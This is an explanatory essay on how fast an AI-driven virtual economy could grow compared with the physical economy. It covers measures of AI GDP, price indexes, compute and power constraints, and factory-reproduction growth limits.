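# Virtual and Physical Economies: Why Their Growth Rates May Diverge and How Much Leakage Matters

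## What is a virtual economy, and what does it mean for one to grow?

A virtual economy consists of all the production and exchange that digital agents carry out on computers, whoever owns them. Its products include software, designs, decisions and online services. The physical economy is everything else: production that moves or transforms matter, and all the work that people do. Economists have begun to study the two together because they might grow at very different speeds. Copying a digital worker can take minutes, while an economy of farms, houses and power stations takes decades to double. If the virtual economy doubled every few months, it is unclear how much of that growth would reach the physical economy.

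A digital agent here is an AI system that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, add that such plans require the agent to enter economic relationships. Their example is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It has to buy, sell, set prices and bargain.

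A programmer who writes code at a laptop works in the physical economy because a person does the work, while an agent that writes the same code works in the virtual one. A warehouse robot lifts boxes in the physical economy, but the model that plans its route provides a virtual service. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which two personal AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation on the same date for different users. One assistant gives way in exchange for a payment in a currency made for agents, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. The bargaining and payment are virtual, but the room and the holiday are physical.

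The boundary is the accounting line across which the virtual and physical economies trade. Leakage is any flow of goods, knowledge, money or disturbances across that line, in either direction.

### The AI island

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) draw the clearest boundary around the virtual economy in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Suppose that every data centre and AI laboratory stood on one island, and that the island were a country. It would have to import everything it needed from people. Its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) would be its final products minus its imports. They call this quantity AI GDP, meaning all the value that comes from AI computation and not from human brainpower.

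The island imports electricity, the labour of the staff who run the data centres, and the labour of the engineers who build and run AI services. Its exports are AI services, which come from inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. Training a model is different, because the result stays on the island. Korinek and McKelvey treat it as investment in "model capital", an asset that improves later inference, much as national accounts already treat research and development. That leaves a short sum:

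AI GDP = AI services sold + model training − electricity − imported labour

Buying chips and data-centre buildings doesn't change the island's GDP, because they are subtracted as imports and added back as investment. They contribute later, through the computing work they do. By this measure, the American part of the island produced about $250 billion in 2025, roughly the revenue of US scheduled passenger airlines.

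Ordinary national accounts don't show most of this activity separately. They spread it across cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and other industries, and they treat most AI output as an intermediate good, meaning one that a firm uses up in making something else. If a law firm spends $1,000 on AI services while preparing a case for which it charges $10,000, GDP rises by $10,000, which already includes the value of the AI services.

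Korinek and McKelvey's island is one of several ways to draw the boundary of a virtual economy. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, describe how their employer, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, might build a "satellite account" for AI. Such an account gathers one kind of activity from across the standard industries. Their approach counts the manufacture of AI chips, which the island excludes, as part of AI production, along with software, computer services and research. They also mention a case for including the construction of data centres. The choice of boundary affects the growth rate, because an AI economy that includes factories must grow partly at the rate that factories do. Either boundary is hard to apply with existing data, since the American tables have no separate entry for AI.

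The island fits the definitions above better, because making chips transforms matter. The fit is imperfect because AI GDP includes a chatbot's answer to a single question, which counts as the work of an "agent" only if the word is used broadly. Like any country's GDP, AI GDP measures production by where it happens and doesn't measure who receives the income, so the island can have a very large GDP even if people who live elsewhere own all of it.

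### Growth in money and growth in output

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Its doubling time is how long output would take to double at that rate, which is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years for a yearly growth rate *g*. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. At 100 per cent a year it doubles in one year, and if it grows tenfold in a year it doubles in about three and a half months.

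What a growth rate measures matters more than the formula used to calculate it. Nominal growth is growth in the money spent on output, while real growth is growth in the output's quantity and quality. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing the effect of price changes. Suppose a firm that sells machine translation of documents halves its price over a year, and its sales volume triples.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
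|---|---|---|---|
| Price per document | $10 | $5 | −50% |
| Documents sold | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Revenue (nominal output) | $1,000 | $1,500 | +50% |
| Output at year 1 prices (real output) | $1,000 | $3,000 | +200% |
| Real output if each translation is also twice as good | $1,000 | $6,000 | +500% |

At these rates, the firm's revenue doubles in about 21 months and its volume in under eight. Adjusted for the better translations, its volume doubles in under five months.

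The last row of the table contains a quality adjustment, which counts a better product as more output. Statistical agencies have made such adjustments for years, using a method called hedonic pricing. They describe a computer or a car as a bundle of characteristics and estimate what the same bundle would cost later. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) cites the American consumer price index for computers, which fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 model would have cost three-quarters less in 2018, although the price shoppers actually paid for a computer did not fall by that much.

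The price adjustment for AI is very large. Korinek and McKelvey track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance, month by month. They correct for the growing length of models' answers, because a customer who pays less per word but needs more words saves less than the fall in the price per word. Their price index falls by about 94 per cent a year. In official statistics, even a yearly fall of 20 to 30 per cent is an outlier. This rapid fall is the main reason they estimate that AI GDP grows by about 145 per cent a year in nominal terms but about 2,600 per cent in real terms.

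How much to trust the larger number depends on what "twice as good" means, which the table assumed. Hedonic methods adjust for products' characteristics but do not directly account for how much buyers value the improvement. Conversable Economist objects that extra speed or power in an AI tool may be worth a great deal up to some point and very little beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by scores on standard tests but concede that the link between scores and usefulness is uncertain. People also use powerful models for simple jobs that weaker ones could do as well. The real growth rate is best read as growth in what the virtual economy could do, and the benefit to its customers may be growing much more slowly.

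### Where the idea came from

Economists first studied virtual economies in online games. Castronova (2001), in *Virtual Worlds*, reported on several months in Norrath, the setting of EverQuest, where players hunted monsters and traded what they found. Players also sold their game money and characters for dollars on auction sites, where buyers of characters paid about $13 for each level of experience. Castronova combined this price with the rate at which players gained levels, which he estimated from a survey with 3,619 responses. He calculated that Norrath produced about $135 million a year, or $2,266 per person, close to the figure for Russia.

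The comparison with Russia is generous because it divides Norrath's output among only the 60,000 or so people who were in the game at any one moment. Divided among its 400,000 subscribers, the same output comes to less than $350 each. Still, the accounting was serious. Norrath had an exchange rate of about a cent to the platinum piece, and a foreign trade in swords and armour that outsiders bought with dollars but that never left the game. Castronova likened this trade to tourism. His price index of 29 goods fell by 29 per cent in under a year, in a world where objects never wore out and players kept adding to the stock.

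By the definitions used here, though, most of Norrath belonged to the physical economy, because people at keyboards did the work. The exceptions were the merchants run by the game's software. They bought any object in unlimited quantities, which in effect set a minimum wage for hunting.

In the earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled an economy in which computers first raise human wages by making workers more productive, then lower them by taking over most jobs. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) goes much further, describing a society of brain emulations, which are computer models that copy the signalling of particular human brains. The emulations do most of the work, nearly all of it in virtual offices, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Humans live comfortably at its margins.

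In a 2011 McKinsey Quarterly article, the economist W. Brian Arthur used an image similar to the AI island. He compared the unseen digital side of business to another American economy anchored off San Francisco, and guessed that it would match the physical economy in size within about two decades.

Korinek came to the subject through theory. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a set of conference slides, objects to the habit of treating humans as agents and machines as objects. In his model both are "entities". Each kind supplies labour, and each absorbs part of the output in order to maintain itself and multiply:

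Xₕ + Xₘ = Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

Here Y is total output, which depends on human labour Lₕ and machine labour Lₘ, the productivity A of each, and a factor T in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The left-hand side divides output between what humans absorb, Xₕ, and what machines absorb, Xₘ. The human terms don't have to be large, and Korinek concludes that an economy of machines alone is possible. He also thought that the two economies had already diverged. *AI and the Future of Work*, a Darden School of Business article about his research, describes a machine-driven economy with two decades of double-digit growth and a human-driven one that had been fairly stagnant for ten years. The island accounts of 2026 are an attempt to measure such divergence properly.

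By 2025 companies were selling AI agents, and the question had become partly how to design a virtual economy. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They expect a vast sandbox economy with a highly permeable boundary to emerge by accident, and they would prefer that people plan it.

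### Is it a separate economy at all?

Every product of the virtual economy needs a chip and electricity. Norrath ran on 40 computers in San Diego. Hanson's emulations live in virtual reality, but the hardware that runs them fills dense, hot cities where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. He expects their economy to double every few weeks, based partly on an estimate of how long factories need to duplicate their own mass. So in his detailed account of a virtual economy, physical production limits how fast the economy can grow, and the factories grow along with the software.

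The island accounts leave more room for virtual and physical growth to diverge. Korinek and McKelvey trace the growth of AI output to larger data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms. Larger data centres need more of everything the island imports, and better chips need factories that can make them. Better algorithms get more output from existing chips and electricity, so to the extent that growth comes from them, the virtual economy can grow without importing more.

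On a more deflationary view, the boundary between the two economies exists only in the accounts. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent economy that arises by itself with a fully open boundary is in practice the same as AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and that a fully sealed one would be useless. On this view, separate growth rates for the two economies mean no more than separate growth rates for computing and hairdressing. That is probably right about today's AI sector, but the distinction is still useful. Economists routinely separate industries that trade abroad from those that cannot, because the two respond differently to the same events.

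The value of this growth to anyone outside the virtual economy is harder to judge, because a real growth rate depends on whose purchases set the prices. In Korinek's model, machines and humans buy different baskets of goods, and the price of the machines' basket falls faster. Real growth in the same economy and year is therefore fast when measured by the machines' prices and slow when measured by the humans'. More generally, real GDP is a good measure of prosperity when everyone has the same tastes and splits their spending in the same proportions at every level of income. Where those conditions fail, Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the link between GDP and prosperity across possible technological futures is weak, and people should often hope for the future in which GDP grows more slowly. Digital agents that buy computing time have very different tastes from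 people who buy food and housing.

*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, December 2026) criticises nearly all economic studies of AI for asking how much productivity will rise, while few ask what the extra productivity is for. It argues that economic growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants. Taken strictly, that standard would exclude whatever agents make for one another unless it eventually serves a person. Korinek and McKelvey do not go that far. They accept that ordinary GDP gives the better account of human welfare, which AI has so far changed only modestly, and they offer AI GDP as a measure of productive capacity. They leave open whether people will see gains in proportion to that capacity.

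## How fast can a virtual economy double when it needs compute and energy?

The virtual economy runs on compute, the computing work that chips do. To grow, it can import more chips and electricity from the physical economy or get more output from what it already has. In the United States it did both in 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that compute doubled about every seven months and real output about every two and a half months. Better algorithms account for most of the difference. Shortages of chips and power can hardly slow the virtual economy while algorithms keep improving at that pace, but they will set its growth rate if the improvement stops.

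### From electricity to AI GDP

There is no official count of the computing work that American AI systems do, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity use, which rises in step with computing work for a given mix of chips. They take projections of how much electricity AI data centres use and divide it among types of chip according to each type's share of the installed stock. They then divide each type's electricity by the power one chip draws to get chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they work. Multiplying chip-hours by hourly rental prices gives spending on compute, and multiplying them by each chip's speed gives physical compute, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

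Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts, and each of its chips uses 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site can run 80,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour all year, the site produces compute worth about $1.4 billion. If the owner then replaces them with chips that do twice the work for the same power, the amount of compute doubles, but spending on it depends on what the new chips rent for.

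To convert compute into output, Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of it goes to inference and half to training and research. For inference, they use their price index of the cheapest model in each performance band on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Because answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, a dollar bought only about 16 times as much output. For training, they borrow an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about 65 per cent a year, so one unit of compute can do what took nearly three units a year earlier.

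To get from production to AI GDP, they set the island's sales of AI services at one and a half times its spending on inference compute. The markup is the return on the models and on the software that delivers them to users. They then subtract the island's imports of electricity and labour. They assume the engineers who build and run the services cost 10 per cent of inference spending, a first guess loosely based on consumer web companies.

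| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37bn | $90bn | $219bn | 9 months |
| Electricity bill | $2.3bn | $5.9bn | $11.9bn | 10 months |
| Compute (H100 equivalents) | 1.1m | 3.4m | 10.7m | 7 months |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42bn | $102bn | $251bn | 9 months |
| Real AI GDP (2023 prices) | $42bn | $1,132bn | $31,213bn | 2.5 months |

Compute grew by about 213 per cent a year, faster than nominal AI GDP (145 per cent) but slower than real AI GDP (2,600 per cent). The last figure in the table, $31 trillion, is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. That is roughly the size of the whole American economy, but people would have bought far less AI output at those prices.

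### How firm is the estimate?

The real figure could be much too high because test scores are only loosely connected to usefulness. But one feature of the price index biases the figure downward. A new top band of performance enters the index only in the month after its introduction, so the index captures cheaper access to existing abilities but not the initial gain from an ability that no earlier model had.

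The even split between training and inference is an assumption based on anecdotal evidence. It matters because the two kinds of output grew at very different rates, inference by about 3,800 per cent a year and training by about 785 per cent. Any fixed split gives a doubling time between 2.3 and 3.8 months. The averaging method also matters. Korinek and McKelvey's figure for AI production, about 2,300 per cent, is the plain average of the two growth rates. A geometric average, which suits quantities that multiply, would give about 1,750 per cent.

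Profit margins are a harder problem. The estimate combines spending derived from costs with a price index based on what customers pay. If sellers cut prices by accepting thinner margins, the cut shows up in the index as greater efficiency. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins held roughly steady, but acknowledge that they cannot observe them well. Revenue figures give some reason to doubt the assumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that major model providers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over about a year. Under Korinek and McKelvey's method, AI services revenue grows 2.4-fold a year. The periods and companies differ, but a fixed markup of 1.5 is unlikely to fit both figures.

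Two further assumptions affect the nominal figures. The electricity series comes from projections that other researchers made in 2024, so the 2025 estimate is partly a forecast. Korinek and McKelvey also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant. If rents fell, actual spending grew more slowly than the table shows. As a check, they made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales, which uses largely separate data. In this estimate, spending grew by 291 per cent in 2024 and 166 per cent in 2025. They judge that the two estimates agree after allowing for the difference in geographic coverage.

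Errors of this kind change doubling times less than they change growth rates. Suppose the estimate of 27-fold yearly growth in real AI GDP is four times too high every year. True growth would be nearly sevenfold, and the doubling time would be about four and a half months instead of two and a half. The doubling time would reach a year only if the estimate were more than thirteen times too high every year.

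### More chips, better chips and better algorithms

The growth in Korinek and McKelvey's tables can be roughly split among more chips, better chips and better algorithms. The electricity bill grew about 2.3-fold a year, which is a fair measure of growth in the number of chips running if power prices held steady. Compute grew faster than the bill, which reflects better chips, and output grew faster still, which reflects better algorithms.

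| Yearly multiple, 2023–25 | Inference | Training | What physical production limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips running | ×2.3 | ×2.3 | Everything: factories, power stations, grids |
| Better chips | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | The pace at which factories can make new designs |
| Better algorithms | ×12 | ×2.8 | Only the compute that research uses |
| Combined | ×39 | ×8.9 | |

Algorithmic progress accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings in inference. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) also identify it as the largest of the three contributors in *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, a short policy brief on the same estimates.

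"Algorithms" is too narrow a label for the ×12, which covers everything that lets a seller charge less for the same performance, including small models that match older large ones and any cut in profit margins. The figure for training is only about a quarter as large, and there is no obvious reason why progress in running models should be so much faster. If the lower figure applied to both, the whole virtual economy would have doubled in just under four months. The widely quoted growth of 2,600 per cent depends on the higher figure.

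Energy data do support a large number, however. The IEA finds that hardware and software advances have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that inference output per unit of electricity rose about 17-fold a year. The two estimates are reasonably close, though they come from different methods. Electricity use has still kept rising because people have moved on to harder tasks. Making a video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

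The split also shows how fast output would grow if progress stalled. If algorithms had stopped improving in 2023, both kinds of output would have grown only as fast as compute, by 213 per cent a year, and doubled every seven months. If chips had stopped improving too, growth would have come only from running more of them, and output would have grown by about 127 per cent a year and doubled every ten months.

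This second calculation treats electricity as the scarce input. If money is scarcer, the relevant measure of chips is compute per dollar, which rose by about 29 per cent a year, compared with 38 per cent for compute per unit of electricity. The rest of the growth in compute then comes from spending, which grew by about 144 per cent a year.

Even the lowest of these rates is far above any physical economy's growth rate to date. But they all cover two years when the supply of running chips more than doubled each year, and that supply comes from outside the virtual economy.

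### How quickly chips and power arrive

Published doubling times for AI hardware range from seven months to more than four years, mostly because the series measure different things. Two of these series come from the IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*. The world's stock of accelerated servers, the kind that run AI, has grown 18-fold since 2020, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA also tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite and estimates that their capacity rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026.

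| What grew | How fast | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of all data centres, world, 2025 | 17% a year | 4.4 years |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, world, 2025 | 50% a year | 20 months |
| Stock of AI servers, world, since 2020 | 18-fold | 14 to 17 months |
| Electricity bill of American AI, 2023–25 | 127% a year | 10 months |
| Compute of American AI, 2023–25 | 213% a year | 7 months |
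| Capacity of 93 large AI sites, 2024–26 | 10-fold in two years | 7 months |

The first row shows slow growth because most of the world's data centres were built before the boom and do ordinary work such as storing files and serving web pages. The last row shows fast growth because it follows a set of new sites that together had less than two gigawatts at the start.

A stock and the yearly additions to it can also grow at different rates. A country with 100,000 AI chips might install 50,000 more in the first year, 100,000 in the second and 200,000 in the third. Installations double every year, but the total stock grows by 50 per cent, then 67 per cent, then 80 per cent, and its growth rate approaches that of installations only if the boom lasts. If the boom ends and installations stay at 200,000 a year, the stock keeps growing as long as the new chips outnumber those that wear out.

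Computing performance has grown faster than power use because chips have improved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in early 2026 that the world's total AI compute was doubling every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the largest single machines had doubled every nine months and their power needs every year. Power at a single site is also limited by what its grid connection can carry. Total power doesn't face that limit, because a company short of power in one place can build in another.

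One disagreement in the table is only partly about definitions. Korinek and McKelvey's figures show the American AI sector's electricity bill doubling in 2025, while the IEA's show the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres worldwide growing by half. The United States may have grown faster than everywhere else, but the American series began as a projection. If American growth were also closer to 50 per cent a year, compute would have doubled in about eleven months instead of seven.

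### Power, grids, packaging and memory

The IEA does not expect the recent pace to last. In its spring 2026 report, it projected that data centres' electricity use would roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that the use of AI-focused centres would triple. Tripling in five years is about 25 per cent a year, half the rate of 2025. The November outlook raised the 2030 total slightly, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI-optimised centres responsible for about three-quarters of the growth. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts capacity at 120 gigawatts now, with another 120 to come by the end of the decade.

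The IEA's spring projection stayed close to the one it had made a year before, although spending had surged. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the agency expected their investment to rise a further 75 per cent in 2026. Its slide deck *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the similar outlook to shortages of energy equipment and computing technology.

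Grids are the most visible obstacle. Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the outlook says that not all of the centres will be built. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report on the outlook, says governments have responded with rules that favour credible applications, sites that bring their own power and sites that can cut their demand when asked. Grid connections still take years in many places. A wind or solar farm takes one to five years to build, and Tom's Hardware reports that transmission work can take three to five times as long.

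Many developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by burning gas on site. By August 2026 they had proposed about 180 gigawatts of such plants in the United States, more than the present capacity of all the world's data centres. In the spring the IEA expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be supplying data centres by 2030. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and turbines are now scarce as well. A site without a grid connection also needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. AI makes those swings severe, since servers' power draw can change by more than half within a second.

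Inside the data centre, the shortages are in memory and advanced packaging. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. In the November outlook, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, bottlenecks in packaging, memory and power equipment are expected "to persist in the coming years", and the forecast of electricity use is lowered because of them.

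Waiting for power holds the virtual economy back more than the cost of power does. Electricity was only about 5 per cent of American spending on AI compute in 2025. Doubling its price would add little to a data centre owner's total costs, which is why companies will accept expensive gas plants to start a year earlier. Finance may be a tighter limit. The largest companies can no longer pay for construction from their own funds, so growth also depends on whether lenders and shareholders stay confident in it.

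The next table estimates the effect of slower hardware growth by applying the IEA's spring projection of 25 per cent more electricity a year to Korinek and McKelvey's figures for inference. The results are only indicative because they combine a world forecast with American data.

| Doubling time of inference output | Chips arrive as in 2023–25 | Power grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms keep improving | 2.3 months | 2.7 months |
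| Algorithms stop improving | 7 months | 15 months |
| Chips stop improving too | 10 months | 38 months |

The doubling time in the top row hardly changes when growth in the number of running chips falls from 127 per cent a year to 25, because algorithms are improving 12-fold a year. The doubling time in the bottom row more than triples. If algorithms improved only at the rate that Korinek and McKelvey use for training, the same fall in chip growth would lengthen the doubling time in the top row from just under four months to just over five.

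The IEA says growth could speed up after 2030, as investment eases these shortages and energy-intensive uses of AI spread. How quickly factories can expand to supply the chips and turbines depends on the physical economy.

### Does hardware set the pace in the end?

The calculations above treat algorithms and hardware as separate sources of growth whose effects multiply. Economists disagree about whether this can continue indefinitely.

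Economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors divide all production into hardware and software. Hardware does the physical work and includes machines and human muscle. Software supplies the instructions and includes computer programs and human thought. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but hardware and software mostly cannot replace each other, because instructions achieve nothing without something to carry them out. In economists' terms, hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one.

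A simple formula with an elasticity of one-half shows what follows. If *H* is hardware and *S* is software, let output be

*Y* = 2 ÷ (1/*H* + 1/*S*)

and suppose that hardware doubles every year while software improves 12-fold.

| Year | Hardware | Software | Output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 3.4 | 243% |
| 2 | 4 | 144 | 7.8 | 127% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,728 | 15.9 | 105% |

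Software keeps improving as fast as before, but within three years output grows at almost the same rate as hardware. If output were the product of software and hardware, as in Korinek and McKelvey's accounts, it would be 13,824 in the third year.

So far the price data fit multiplication better. Between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed for a given test score fell by a large factor every year, with no sign of a floor. But that evidence concerns a fixed level of performance. Running a model of any given ability must take some minimum amount of computing, and nobody knows how far away that minimum is. Multiplication could also hold over the range observed so far, with hardware becoming the limit later. Growiec's model shows the same sequence, with growth fastest while software is still catching up.

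Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025) starts from a different property of AI. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas educating a human worker improves only that worker. If a virtual economy doubles its compute, it can run twice as many copies and also use twice as much compute for training, which makes every copy better. Output therefore more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

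In symbols, let *I* be the compute used for inference and *T* the compute used for training, and suppose that a copy's usefulness rises with *T* to some power *b*:

*Y* = *I* × *T* ^*b*

If both kinds of compute double, output rises by a factor of 2^(1+*b*). If *b* were one-half, for illustration, that factor would be about 2.8. If compute doubled every seven months, output would then double about every five months, even without better algorithms.

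If the virtual economy could use its income to buy any number of chips at a constant price, each doubling would bring in enough income to make the next doubling come sooner, and growth would accelerate without limit. If factories and power stations instead hold the growth of compute to a steady rate, increasing returns make output grow 1 + *b* times as fast as compute, but the hardware supply still limits growth and keeps it from accelerating.

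Growiec's model and Epoch's argument therefore differ less than they first appear to. In Growiec's model, output ends up growing at the same rate as hardware, while in Epoch's argument it grows somewhat faster. Neither gives a reason to expect output to double every two and a half months for long if compute takes fifteen months to double. Only better algorithms can sustain that pace, by getting more from each chip year after year.

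### When AI improves the algorithms

AI now does part of the research that produces better algorithms, so the fastest-growing part of the virtual economy could speed itself up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

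Korinek and McKelvey's data stop in 2025, so their estimates don't include any acceleration since then. METR's estimate doesn't imply that AI GDP now doubles twice as fast, because it concerns what the best models can do, whereas the price index tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance. AI also probably improves fastest on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define.

The research also needs chips. Korinek and McKelvey's training half includes running experiments and producing artificial training data, as well as training finished models. A research team with a thousand ideas and enough compute to test ten has to choose among them, and AI researchers who think of more ideas make that choice harder without reducing the compute each test needs. So the ×12 and ×2.8 in the table of growth sources are, to some unknown extent, the result of compute tripling every year. If chips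 arrived more slowly, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, and the top row of the forecast above is too optimistic.

However, better AI researchers might need less compute for each discovery by choosing more promising experiments or learning more from small ones. The METR estimate gives this some support, since the pace rose while hardware grew no faster than usual by every series above. But Anthropic's own chip supply may have grown faster than average.

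### Thinking faster and growing faster

Digital agents can think much faster than humans, but their economy need not grow faster by the same factor. People who sometimes argue that it must are confusing the level of output with its growth rate.

If the agents in a virtual economy suddenly work a thousand times as fast without using more compute, output rises a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, at once. After that, the economy grows at the same rate as before. If its compute doubles every seven months and nothing else improves, its output also doubles every seven months, but from a much higher starting point. For output to double a thousand times as often, the economy would need to double its chips every five hours.

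A set of chips can usually run a few agents quickly or many agents slowly, with roughly the same total work done. A company may gladly pay to get an answer today instead of next week, but it gives up other work those chips could have done.

An agent that works a thousand times as fast as a person could do about 600 years of human work in the seven months that compute takes to double, and 2,000 years of work during a two-year wait for a power transformer. Much of that work could go into using existing chips better, but it wouldn't make the transformer arrive sooner unless the agent found a way to speed up the factory.

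Faster thinking helps where thinking causes the delay. Suppose a data centre takes 24 months to finish, with six for design and planning and 18 for construction and equipment. Agents that did the design and planning a thousand times faster would finish it in about four hours, cutting the total time by a quarter. Another thousandfold speedup would save only about four more hours. Agents can speed up only part of the process for permits and grid applications, because they can prepare the documents overnight but officials still have to read them.

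In software research, faster workers could raise the growth rate itself, because they can shorten the time between one improvement and the next. But many experiments take time to run, however quickly the agents read the results. A training run that occupies a data centre for a month can be shortened only with a more efficient method or more chips.

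## How fast could the physical economy double?

The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes about 23 years to double. Almost all of it is still physical, so we can use the same rate for the physical economy. A shortage of workers, who cannot be manufactured, is the main limit on growth.

Suppose a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists. Ten more lathes would raise its output a little, because nobody would have to wait for a repair, but most of the new machines would stand idle. Economists often describe a whole economy in a similar way, with the formula

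*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and *L* is labour. The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, as Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he calls human time and attention the economy's one permanent shortage. Doubling the capital alone raises output by 26 per cent. Adding the same amount of capital again brings only another 18 per cent of the original output. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output.

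Because the workforce grows slowly, extra investment soon stops paying for itself, and most long-run growth has had to come from better technology. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. He argues that if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, it could also operate robots, and the supply of labour would then grow as fast as factories could make robots and chips.

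### A factory that makes factories

In such an economy, growth depends on how fast the stock of machines can reproduce itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the limit. This limit, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and its technology stays fixed.

In the simplest case, the economy has only one good, factories. Suppose each factory makes 0.9 of a new factory a year and loses 0.1 of itself to wear. The stock of factories then grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year. Each addition starts producing at once, so growth compounds continuously, and after *t* years there are e^(0.8*t*) factories for every original one. The stock doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.87 years, or about ten months, and grows by 123 per cent over a full year.

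When an economy makes more than one good, its growth rate also depends on how it divides its machines between them. Suppose one machine can make either one tonne of steel a year or, using one tonne of steel, one new machine a year, and nothing wears out. Half the machines must make steel, so a stock of 100 machines yields 50 new ones a year, and the economy grows by 50% a year. If it started with 90 machines making steel and 10 making machines, it would grow by 10% a year until it rebalanced. If the ore became so poor that each tonne of steel took two machines, two-thirds of the machines would have to make steel, and growth would fall from 50% to about 33% a year.

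Real economies have hundreds of such goods. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Combined with figures for each industry's equipment, the tables give the von Neumann rate as the largest *g* for which

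*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

has a solution with positive outputs. Here *x* lists the output of every industry. The table *A* gives the materials that each industry uses per unit of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital and *B* the capital it needs. All output goes to materials, replacements and new capital, and nothing is left for people to consume.

### What 398 industries imply

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of online essays, applies this method to American tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all work and that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. Each industry must buy robots and compute in proportion to its wage bill, so labour still costs something. In the central case, Binder prices a robot body at $30,000, on the grounds that it uses much the same parts as a car. If it worked around the clock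 in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. An AI server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and replaces more than a hundred workers.

On these assumptions, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year and double in ten and a half months. That would require plants to run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation. At present working hours, the rate is 0.56 and doubling takes 15 months. If robots and compute both cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. That test doesn't cover all the uncertainty, since plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

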